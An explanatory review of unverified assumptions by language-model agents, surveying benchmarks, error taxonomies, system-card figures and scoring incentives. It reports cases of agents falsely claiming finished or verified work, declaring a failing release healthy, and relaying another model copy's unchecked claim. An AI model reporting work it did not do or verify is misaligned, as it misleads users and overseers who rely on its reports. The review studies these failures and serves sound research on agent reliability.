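# Unverified assumptions in language-model agents, and whether a second model reduces them

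## What is an unverified assumption in an agent's work?

A language model is a program that continues text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands, query a database or send messages until it ends the task. People use agents to write and repair software, manage calendars and project boards, and set up servers. Some of an agent's mistakes come from hard problems, but others look avoidable because the agent acts on an unverified assumption. This is a statement about the system it is working on, such as the contents of a file or the value of a setting, that the agent makes without having looked. One proposed remedy is a second model that advises the first, reviews its work or checks its claims.

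### The agent loop and its record

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says that every agent has the same loop at its core. The program around the model first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it stops when the model writes a message to the user, which may be a report of finished work or a question.

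The model has no direct access to the disk or the database and works only from the text of its instructions, its own earlier output, and tool results. If neither the prompt nor a tool result contains a fact about the system, the model can only supply it from what it learned in training. Training is a poor source for the details of one company's server because, as *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, the knowledge stored in the model's parameters does not include the state of a particular user's environment.

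Researchers call the full record of one run a trajectory. It includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

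### Three conditions

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a nightly job that has become slow. The job goes through a shop's customers and fetches each customer's rows from a table called orders. The agent reads the source code and finds the query. It writes that the orders table already has an index on customer_id, concludes that the query must be at fault, and rewrites it.

An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table, so a missing one could easily explain the slowness. The agent has a working connection to the database, but it never ran `\d orders`, the PostgreSQL command that lists the table's columns and indexes without changing anything.

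The sentence about the index is an unverified assumption because it meets three conditions:

1. The agent relies on the claim.
2. Nothing in the trajectory supports the claim.
3. A check was available.

If the table turns out to have no such index, the assumption is also a false premise.

An agent's actions can show that it relies on a claim, even if it never states the claim. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on command-line tasks, describes an agent that tried to move into the folder of a code repository. The command failed and printed nothing. The agent then acted as if it were inside the repository and built an entire website in the wrong folder. It could have checked its location by printing the name of the current folder. An agent can also make an unsupported claim without relying on it, such as a passing remark about indexes in a run that never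 touches the database.

Support means anything in the record that bears on the claim, such as a tool result, a file the agent has read, or a statement by the user. If the developer had written in the request that the `orders` table has an index on `customer_id`, the agent would have had support for its claim, and any mistake would have been the developer's. General experience does not count as support. Tables of orders often have such an index, which makes the claim plausible but does not show that this table has one.

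Evidence can also become outdated. If the agent lists a table's indexes at the start and later runs a script that drops and rebuilds the table, the earlier listing no longer establishes which indexes exist. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) addresses such mismatches between an agent's beliefs about a changing environment and the environment's actual state. Its method has the agent query selected parts of the environment during the task, correct its beliefs and plan again.

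The third condition excludes assumptions that the agent had no way to check. An agent without permission to access the database cannot list the indexes, and the best it can do is say so or ask. Some cases are hard to classify. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents on replicas of office software, and one task involved a high-priority ticket in Linear, a project-management service. Linear rejected the word "HIGH" because it required a number. The model, gpt-oss-120b, queried the service for its data format, got an empty reply and guessed 3, but the correct value was 2. Whether that guess meets the third condition depends on whether the model could have found the value another way, such as by looking up a ticket that already had high priority.

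### Neighbouring faults

Much of the literature calls all of this "hallucination", but papers define the word very differently. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, applies it to fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work, which includes almost every fault in this area, and lists five types and eighteen causes. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses the term more strictly, for actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of the run or to what the agent currently observes, and separates these from actions that are merely wrong. The index claim fits this stricter definition awkwardly, because it goes beyond what the agent has seen without contradicting it.

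The guide that Pysklo and colleagues wrote for labelling errors comes closer to the distinction needed here. It defines an "assumption error" as guessing without checking and a "hallucination" as asserting invented facts as known truth. The agent in the index example does both, because it guesses and words the guess as a fact, so two annotators could reasonably disagree over the label. A test that depends less on tone is whether there was a system to consult. If the developer pastes the slow query into a chat window with no tools attached, and the model replies that the table has an index named idx_orders_customer, the model has fabricated a fact that it had no way to check. It should have said that it did not know, whereas the agent with a database connection should have looked up the index.

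An agent can also check a fact and misread the result. Suppose the agent does run `\d orders`, the output lists an index on customer_region, and the agent takes it for one on customer_id. The claim is still false, but the agent consulted the right source. Zhao and colleagues list these as separate causes of error. A "false premise" is acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment, while "output misreading" is misinterpreting what a command printed. They also use "ignored signal" for an agent that continues despite evidence against its assumption, and "premature action" for one that acts before basic verification. Premature action is hard to distinguish from a false premise, since an agent that skips a basic check is usually assuming what the check would show.

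A false premise can be hard to distinguish from a misreading, as the leading example from Zhao and colleagues shows. An agent had to create a shared folder and put `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, in front of its command. This produced an error saying that `sudo` could not be found, which meant only that the program was not installed. The agent also tried a joined command to make the folder and then, with `sudo`, create a user group. A shell runs the second half of such a command only if the first half succeeds, so getting the `sudo` error again was a sign that the folder now existed. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues count this as a false premise because the agent never checked what rights it had, but one could equally say that it misread the output twice.

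An unverified assumption is less serious when the agent says it is guessing. The agent might write that it hasn't looked at the indexes and that the rewrite will help only if the orders table has an index on customer_id. If it installs the rewrite anyway, it is still relying on a claim it could have checked and didn't, but the developer knows which claim to test. If the agent instead makes no change until somebody has checked for the index, it isn't relying on the claim, so the first condition isn't met.

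Other gaps remain however much the agent investigates. The developer said "speed up the job" but did not say whether the job may reuse yesterday's totals for customers with no new orders, or whether a new index would be welcome if it made each incoming order slightly slower to save. The database does not contain either answer. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studies gaps of this sort in generated code. It defines an "implicit assumption" by three conditions: the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request while producing meaningfully different code. In one example, the request is for a login system, and the generated code stores passwords with MD5, a weak method, although a strong one would also have satisfied the request.

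Wu's third condition distinguishes the password case from the index case. Several ways of storing passwords fit the request, and the choice is the user's, whereas the database determines the one correct answer about the index. The two cases therefore have different remedies. When the request leaves a gap, Wu says the agent can ask the user or state the assumptions behind its answer so that the user can correct them.

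Developers of agents write this division into the agents' instructions. *Plan prompt (#9877)*, a change to Codex's planning instructions preserved in a mirrored copy of the code, divides uncertainty into discoverable facts and preferences. The agent must search for facts before it asks the user, but should ask about preferences early. A later revision, *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, adds that if the user does not reply, the agent proceeds with the option it recommended and records it as an assumption in the final plan. Under these rules, asking the developer whether the orders table has an index would also be a fault, though a small one, because the agent could find out with one command.

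The last related fault is the false report of finished work. Suppose the agent ends by saying that it created the index and cut the job's running time to four minutes, but it did neither. This claim is about the agent's own actions, so the trajectory is enough to refute it. Pysklo and colleagues print such a run in full. The user wanted a new "hub", a shared collection of files in the storage service Box, containing certain files from a folder. Claude Haiku 4.5, working without the service's documentation, tried to add the files to a collection that it had neither created nor looked up, and got an empty reply. It then listed the existing collections and found only one, called Favorites. Its final message still claimed that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. The run contains both an unchecked belief about how the service worked, which led to the failure, and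 a false report of success.

Agents can also give false reports in good faith. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that a coding agent reports its work as finished after it passes the agent's own tests, although these may have overlooked an error. This is closer to an unverified assumption than to a fabrication, because the agent gathered evidence but thought it proved more than it did.

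### When the assumption is true

A claim can meet all three conditions and still be true. If `orders` does have the index, the rewrite may be exactly what the job needed.

An unverified assumption is still a fault of method when it happens to be right. Suppose two companies have the same source code and make the same request, but only one has the index. The agent reads the same text at both before it writes its sentence about the index, so it has no more reason to write that sentence at one company than at the other. The developer can't tell from the sentence whether the agent checked, and anyone who needs to be sure still has to run the command. Tests that grade only the final result also miss the fault, because they pass the run where the assumption was right by luck.

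No agent can check everything. Each command assumes that the shell works and that the disk is not corrupt, and an agent that verified all of this would never start its task. It has to choose which claims to check. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *c* the resources needed for a check that would reliably catch the error. The check is worth making when *c* < *pL*. In the index example, *c* is perhaps two seconds. If a wrong guess wastes four hours of a developer's time, or 14,400 seconds, the check is worth making when the chance of error exceeds 1 in 7,200. That includes an agent that is right about such indexes 999 times in 1,000.

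By the same inequality, going ahead without a check is often reasonable when the check is slow or expensive and a mistake would be easy to undo. *Ask the World Before Acting* gives its agent a limited query budget and has it prioritize its queries. *L* tends to be larger for agents than for chat assistants, because a user can ignore a bad answer, but a bad action changes the system, sometimes in ways that are hard to reverse, as *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* stresses. An agent that deletes an index because it wrongly assumes a duplicate exists does more damage than one that rewrites a query unnecessarily.

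### The roles of a second model

The executor is the model that does the task and acts on the system, here the one that rewrites the query. A second model can serve as an advisor, a reviewer or a verifier. An advisor guides the executor during the task without acting on the system itself, and might tell it to list the indexes before changing anything. A reviewer reads the finished work and comments on it or rewrites it, and might point out a flaw in the new query. A verifier judges a claim or a result against evidence, sometimes with its own tools, and could run `\d orders` to check whether the index exists.

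## How are unverified assumptions counted, and how common are they?

A second model is worth adding only if the executor makes unverified assumptions often enough to matter, and published figures vary widely. On command-line tasks, Zhao and colleagues traced 30.7% of failed runs to a false premise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports unverified guesses stated as fact in 41 of 886 everyday uses, or 4.6%. Wu found at least two implicit assumptions in each of 180 pieces of generated code. These results are compatible because the researchers counted different things and divided by different totals.

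### How annotators turn runs into counts

The errors in a trajectory aren't marked, so someone has to read it and decide what went wrong. Suppose the agent from the earlier example claims that the orders table has an index and rewrites the query, but the nightly job stays slow. A test of the job's running time shows only that the agent failed, so an annotator reads the trajectory and looks for the step responsible.

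An agent may make several errors in one run, such as misreading a log message and forgetting an instruction. The annotator can record every error or only the one that decided the outcome, and then assigns each recorded error a category from a fixed list, such as "false premise" or "missing knowledge".

A second annotator labels the same material, and the researchers compare the results. Simple percentage agreement is too generous, because two people who assigned labels at random would still match sometimes. Most researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa:

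κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Wu's study, two developers chose the same category for 88.3% of assumptions and kappa was 0.85, which implies that pₑ was about 22%.

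A high kappa shows that people can apply a set of categories consistently, but not that the categories are the right ones or that the annotators worked independently.

### Failures on the command line

Zhao and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a collection of 240 tasks for agents that work through a command line. Each task consists of an instruction, an isolated machine to work on, and tests that score the agent only on the machine's final state.

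The team paired seven models with three scaffolds, the programs that run the agent loop. Three of the models were closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and four had openly published weights (Devstral 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). The scaffolds were MiniSWE, a minimal interface; OpenHands, a larger platform with many tools; and Terminus2, which operates a terminal directly.

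Running all 21 pairings on all 240 tasks would have produced 5,040 trajectories, but 1,197 runs crashed or never finished. To compare the pairings on equal terms, the team kept 89 tasks that covered all 21 pairings. A few more losses left 1,794 usable trajectories. About 71% of the data came from runs that other researchers had already published. The agents succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184.

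For each failed run, annotators marked the "decisive error", meaning the error that determined the failure. It need not be the agent's first mistake, since agents often make mistakes and correct them. The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Annotators judged which error was decisive by reading the whole failed run, but they didn't test that judgement by rerunning the task with that step corrected.

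Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each annotation and cited evidence for it. Two people then reviewed the full trajectory and settled the labels. Their kappa for the cause of the error was 0.83. If that value refers to the nine causes in the table below, they agreed on about 86% of runs before discussing them. Some of this agreement may come from the draft, because a plausible suggestion from Claude could lead both people to the same label in a doubtful case.

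| Group | Cause of the decisive error | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | Acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | Misunderstood a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | Carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
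| | Premature action | Acted before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the field, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | Chose a sensible approach but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Met an outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | | 0.6% |

False premises were the most common cause of failure, with about 360 failed runs. One was the run in which an agent mistook a missing `sudo` program for a lack of permission. The agent then created the shared folder in its home directory, set the owner and access rules, and ran a command confirming that the rules were correct, although the folder was the wrong one. The run counts once toward the false-premise total, regardless of how many other mistakes the agent made.

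The 30.7% figure doesn't quite match the three conditions for an unverified assumption (reliance, no support, an available check). It excludes premature actions, which are closely related and would raise it to 34.4%. But it includes assumptions about the task, and an agent that misjudged an ambiguous instruction may have had no way to check, because a benchmark run has no user to ask.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse available information than because they lack ability. This conclusion combines two faults that need different remedies. An agent that forgets a requirement, misreads an output or ignores a warning already has the information in its trajectory, so rereading the trajectory could reveal the mistake. These causes account for 23.4% of failures. An agent that acts on a false premise has often never collected the information. If it never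 checked whether a table has an index, for example, rereading the trajectory will not show whether one exists. The `sudo` case, which could also be classed as a misreading, falls somewhere in between.

The epistemic group was the largest in all 21 pairings, with shares ranging from 44% for Qwen3 Coder with OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 with Terminus2. The runs date from May 2025 onward, and developers have since released much stronger models. The finding is good evidence that false premises were a leading cause of failure in that generation of agents, but the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

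### Assumptions in generated code

Wu looked for assumptions in the code itself, whether or not anything failed. The benchmark contains 180 programming tasks with ambiguous prompts and lists 676 implicit assumptions in the code that models generated for them, with two to five per task and a mean of 3.8. Because Wu chose ambiguous prompts, these numbers don't measure how often ordinary requests leave details unspecified.

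One prompt asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o solved it in seven lines and made four decisions that the prompt had left open. Its function returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers. It also assumes there is only one valid pair, returns an empty list if there is none, and uses extra memory to run faster.

Wu sorted such decisions into six categories:

| Category | What the code settles without instructions | Share of tasks |
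|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Which inputs to expect, and whether to check them | 86% |
| Error policy | How to report a failure | 81% |
| Performance | Which algorithm or data structure to use | 76% |
| Data format | What form the result takes | 75% |
| Persistence | Where and how to store data | 4% |
| Security | How to handle passwords, encryption and access | 3% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because most tasks contain several kinds of assumption. The code for 86% of tasks contained at least one assumption about its input, for example that a list would never be empty. This isn't an error rate, since an assumption about input may be exactly what the user wanted. Assumptions about persistence and security are rare because few of the tasks involve stored data or passwords. Wu warns against treating them as unimportant, since one weak method of storing passwords can compromise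 a whole system.

The taxonomy is based on only 30 code samples. GPT-4o proposed labels for them, and Wu corrected and grouped the labels over three rounds. Input validation and error policy were the hardest categories to tell apart. A line that rejects an empty list could belong to either, depending on whether it is meant to enforce a requirement on the caller or to determine how the function signals failure.

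The kappa of 0.85 only partly addresses the concern about relying on a single author. Two developers sorted 111 assumptions (109 elsewhere in the paper) into six categories that Wu had already defined. The assumptions came from the same 30-task subset Wu had used to develop the categories, so this didn't test the categories on new material. The developers' agreement shows that other people can use Wu's categories, but not that they would have found the same assumptions or devised the same six groups. Wu reports that the categories also covered the rest of the benchmark, but says this doesn't establish that they are complete for other languages, repositories or development settings.

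Scores for automatic counting depend heavily on what counts as a match. Wu tested how well open-source models could extract the assumptions, using the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of real items that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.816 under the looser rule and 0.66 when the description also had to name the same design decision as the reference list.

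Most of these assumptions aren't unverified assumptions in the stricter sense, because the model had nothing to check. A model that writes one function from one prompt can't see how other code will use it. In a real repository, an agent could search for every call to the function and check whether any could pass an empty list. If it made the same silent decision about input without looking, that would be an unverified assumption.

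### Where TRAIL would put the error

An earlier scheme, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), recorded every error in a trajectory but had no category for unchecked assumptions. *TRAIL* includes 148 annotated trajectories from two kinds of agent. One kind used o3-mini to answer research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the other used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through the steps in order and marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trajectory.

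The scheme divides errors into reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. The index claim would probably count as a "language-only" hallucination, which is a type of reasoning error. Deshpande and colleagues give the example of an agent that stated the wind speed in Paris without checking it with its search tool. In another case, a coding agent said that a variable did not seem to contain the file paths it expected. The annotator applied the same label because the agent had no evidence for this and had not explored further.

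The `sudo` case would more likely fall under "tool output misinterpretation", which covers making assumptions about a tool's output or using it in the wrong context. So would the case of the agent that got no output from a failed command and assumed it had entered the repository. Unverified assumptions are therefore spread over at least two TRAIL categories. Each also contains other faults, so its total wouldn't show how many errors the agent could have avoided by checking.

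Reviewers also had trouble with language-only hallucinations, the category nearest to unverified assumptions. They re-examined 63 trajectories and changed between 5% and 6% of the steps, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But language-only hallucinations accounted for 21% of the changes in the coding runs and 23% in the research runs, so this was one of the least settled labels. Reviewers are also likely to agree more with existing labels than they would if they labelled the trajectories from scratch.

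One advantage of TRAIL for counting unverified assumptions is that its annotators could, in principle, mark a lucky guess as an error. They didn't look up facts outside the trajectory, so they had to judge whether the agent had evidence for a claim, often without knowing whether the claim was true. Zhao and colleagues' method can't count lucky guesses, because a true premise wouldn't be the decisive error in a failed run.

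Deshpande and colleagues deliberately made errors more likely in the coding runs, for example by limiting the length of the agent's output. Nearly 42% of all the errors they found were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. Their dataset is useful for studying what kinds of errors agents make, but it is a poor guide to how often agents make them in normal use.

### Unchecked guesses in Anthropic's system cards

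System cards describe the tests developers ran on a new model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, has a category very close to "unverified assumption", called "states an unverified guess as fact". A related label, "skipped cheap verification", applies when the model states an easy-to-check guess as fact.

Anthropic had Claude search transcripts of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of the model. One prompt asked for clear problems that seemed fixable, and the other asked for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would surprise colleagues. Anthropic then grouped the issues by type. The group for unverified guesses had 41 entries, the most of the five groups that Anthropic illustrates with examples. That is a rate of 4.6% of uses, with a sampling range of roughly 3% to 6%. The main uncertainty is whether Claude flagged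 issues correctly and how many it missed.

In the leading example, a user released a change to a live system and asked the model to monitor it. The model reported that the release looked healthy, but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. An hour later, it still found no reason to reverse the change. During the investigation that followed, it attributed another alert to the release, although that alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. The claim came from a second copy of the model, and the first passed it on without comparing the times.

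Anthropic put some similar cases in other groups. In 16 of them, the model reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one, the model edited a workflow for a revenue report, ran several checks that didn't execute it, and described it as "verified end-to-end". The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. Anthropic labelled this "skipped cheap verification" too. If the groups don't overlap, adding these 16 would raise the count to 57, or 6.4% of uses. In another three cases, the model invented details.

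Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 instead reports tests designed to catch unchecked assumptions. For one test, called "lazy investigation", Anthropic wrote small codebases in which the obvious guess about the code is wrong. For example, a function might accept a number and silently cap it before using it. The model has to say what value the function will use, and can find out by tracing the number through several files. Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was wrong 25% of the time.

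In another test, "overconfidence", the user asks for the exact command to run a tool that did not appear in the model's training data. In one version, the user quotes a teammate's command that contains a subtle mistake, and the model should use its tools to test the command before confirming it. Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly. In the other version, the model has no tools to check with, so it should admit that it doesn't know. That version measures fabrication more than unverified assumptions.

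These scores don't show that Opus 4.8 had stopped making such assumptions. Anthropic describes the tests as simple "toy" evaluations that are less predictive of long sessions, where the faults are most likely. The same card gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, two of them labeled "cheap verification skipped". A model that can trace a value through a few files when that is the whole task may still skip a check during hours of other work.

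The Opus 4.8 card also has a test called "false premises", which measures whether the model corrects a mistaken premise supplied by the user. Zhao and colleagues use the same term for an assumption that the agent makes itself, so the two results are not interchangeable.

Another problem is that Claude did the flagging in Anthropic's sample of 886 everyday uses. *Failure as a Process* had people finalize every label, because models often misjudge code. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for agreement between Claude and human annotators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection concerns the Opus 4.8 card, but it also applies to this sample. If Claude tends to treat a certain guess as obvious,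 it may be less likely to flag that guess in another Claude's transcript.

Anthropic tested its models for favouritism by showing them transcripts of an agent's work, attributing some to Claude and others to another company's model, and comparing the scores. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. This result doesn't settle whether models share blind spots, because a fair grader can still miss an error it would have made itself.

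Results from TRAIL also suggest caution about automatic labels. Deshpande and colleagues asked eight models to find and categorize errors that people had marked. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research runs and 5% on the coding runs for getting both the category and the location right. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be much better, but confirming that requires comparing their labels with those of human annotators.

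### Why the figures can't be compared

The studies differ in what they count as a case and in the total they divide by:

| Study | What counts as a case | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A false premise that decided the failure | Failed runs | 30.7% |
| Wu | At least one assumption about input | Tasks with ambiguous prompts | 86% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Any error an annotator noticed | All marked errors | No separate category |
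| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A guess stated as fact that Claude flagged | Everyday uses | 4.6% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | A wrong answer about misleading code | Test questions | 25% |

The share of failures due to false premises can rise even when an agent makes no more unverified assumptions than before. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 200 runs, 30 because of false premises and 70 because it lacks knowledge. A better-informed model replaces it and fails only 20 of 200 runs for lack of knowledge, but still fails 30 because of false premises. The share of failures due to false premises has doubled from 30% to 60%, although false premises still cause failures in 15% of all runs.

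Zhao and colleagues' data contain a similar effect. Epistemic errors caused failures in nearly the same share of all runs for Claude Sonnet 4 with Terminus2 (48%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro with MiniSWE (46%). As a share of failed runs, the figures are much further apart, at 80% for Claude and 57% for Gemini, because Claude failed 60% of its tasks and Gemini failed 81%.

The 30.7% can be converted in the same way. Of all 1,794 runs, including the successes, about 20% failed because of a false premise. This is still more than four times Anthropic's 4.6%, but the two figures do not show that newer models make a quarter as many unverified assumptions. The benchmark tasks were hard enough that agents failed two thirds of them, whereas Anthropic sampled ordinary work and counted only what Claude considered a clear problem. One use is also not equivalent to one run. The release-monitoring session lasted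 more than 480 turns, which gives an agent far more opportunities to guess than 27 steps do.

The measured frequency of unverified assumptions also depends on how many errors annotators label in each run. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that an index exists, then misreads an error message, and finally fails to save its work. Zhao and colleagues would label only the decisive error, so if that was the failure to save, they would not count the assumption about the index. The TRAIL annotators would label all three errors, but the assumption's share of the total would depend on how many minor formatting errors they had also recorded.

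Zhao and colleagues' figures for fabricated success show how much this choice can matter. Fabrication accounted for 15% of failed runs when they gave each run a single label for what the agent mainly did after the failure had become irreversible, but 26% when they counted every run in which fabrication appeared. False premises might show a similar gap, but the study reports a count only for decisive ones.

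Counts based on failed runs also miss unverified assumptions in successful ones. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. The paper's table of causes covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many of those errors were false premises. An unverified assumption that turned out to be true wouldn't appear even among the recovered errors, because nothing went wrong.

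The number of true but unchecked assumptions could be very large. If a fraction *p* of an agent's unchecked assumptions are false, there are (1 − *p*)/*p* true ones for every false one. At *p* = 0.1, the roughly 360 decisive false premises would correspond to more than 3,200 true assumptions that the agents were equally wrong not to check. None of these studies measures *p*, so the real total could be much smaller or larger.

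Anthropic's misleading codebases partly avoid this problem by making the natural guess false, so a model that skips the check usually gets the answer wrong. This measures how often a model fails to check when the natural guess is wrong, but gives little information about how often that guess is wrong in everyday work. An experimenter could also turn the earlier comparison of two companies into a test by giving an agent the same task on two copies of a system, only one of which has the index. If the agent makes the same claim about both, the experimenter can count it as unverified even on the copy where it's true.

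## Why do models assume when they could check?

The agent in the index example has a working database connection, so it could check its claim with one command. Researchers have proposed several reasons why agents skip such checks. Training teaches a model what most systems look like, so it has a plausible answer before it looks. Most tests never score "I don't know" above a guess. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how its attempts turn out, can reward an assumption that happens to be right, and when steps are limited, every check uses one up. An agent also rereads its own earlier text and may treat a guess in it as something it has already checked. In experiments from 2026, changing the reward, the budget or the text in the context changed how much agents checked. There is weaker evidence that agents skip checks because they know what most systems look like, and it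 comes mostly from theory and from researchers' readings of failed runs.

### When a check is worth making

An agent should check an assumption when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the assumption is wrong, *L* is the time lost if it is, and *c* is the time a check takes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the orders table has no index on customer_id, a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes of the developer's time, and a check takes one minute. Skipping the check loses 6 minutes on average, so the agent should check. Skipping is better only if the chance of error is below 1 in 60, or about 1.7%.

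An agent can misapply this rule by underestimating *p*. Its incentives can also be wrong, because a check uses up its limited steps, while the lost hour is the developer's and may not affect the agent's score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a needless tool call and an invented answer need separate thresholds because they do different amounts of harm.

An agent following the rule wouldn't check everything. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent resolved 72.28% of its tasks when a trained verifier intervened at 0.47% of steps, but 67.16% when it intervened at every step. Verification in that paper means sampling several candidate steps and ranking them, so a poor ranking can make the work worse. Running a command to list a table's indexes carries little of that risk.

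### The usual answer

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large collection of text. That text describes many order tables, many of which have an index on the customer number. It doesn't describe this shop's table, so the model is most likely to write a sentence that fits the usual table.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model will make errors after pretraining even if its training text contains none. The paper's clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once estimates how much the model has never seen. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three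 different wrong dates.

A guess about an index is much safer than a guess about a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. If nine such tables in ten have the index, the model will usually be right, and it has seen nothing to suggest that this table is the exception. The theorem applies only to models before any further training, and Kalai and colleagues stress that a model could learn to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. It also covers only what a model writes, so it doesn't predict whether an agent with tools will run a command first.

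Evidence from agents comes from people reading failed runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a type of failure in which an agent treats patterns from earlier experience as universally true, for example by inventing parts of a database's structure. The run from Zhao and colleagues in which an agent built a website in the wrong folder fits this description. The command that failed printed nothing, as it also does when it succeeds, so the agent took the silence to mean success. That explanation is plausible but untested. A test would keep the task the same, vary how typical the system looks, and count the agent's checks.

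Agents sometimes check even when they have a likely answer. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, load data files in an unknown format. The file's name hinted at three properties, such as which character separates the columns. The most likely value of each was right about 67% of the time, so guessing all three would succeed in roughly 30% of cases. The model could test a property before running its code, and it ran at least one such test in every task. This may be because the researchers listed these tests among the few available actions, whereas an agent at an ordinary command line has to think of the check itself.

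### Scoring that favours guesses

Kalai and colleagues also argue that tests teach models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

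*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* > *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues base their claim that current benchmarks favour guessing on a survey of ten popular ones. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include SWE-bench, where an agent's software repair counts as correct if it passes the tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a flawed answer. Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether training models under different scoring rules changed their behaviour.

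Their argument compares guessing with abstaining, but an agent can also check. Suppose a question asks whether the orders table has the index, the agent's guess is right 90% of the time, and a check is free and reliable:

| What the agent does | Average score, right-or-wrong | Average score, 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without looking | 0.9 | 0 |
| Says it doesn't know | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the command, then answers | 1 | 1 |

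Right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model with no way to check would bluff, but it can't by itself explain why an agent skips a free check, because checking scores higher than guessing under both rules. The effort of checking must matter too. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a check adds only 0.1 points, so the agent does better by guessing if the effort outweighs that gain. With the 9-point penalty, a check is worth making unless the effort outweighs 1 point. Kalai and colleagues note that search tools don't remove the incentive to guess either, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

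In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) changed how an agent was scored, although they measured whether it stopped when it should, not whether it checked. They gave it tasks it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The right response was to stop and name the obstacle. They left the model, GPT-5.5, unchanged and searched for better instructions and control code for it, keeping whichever version scored highest.

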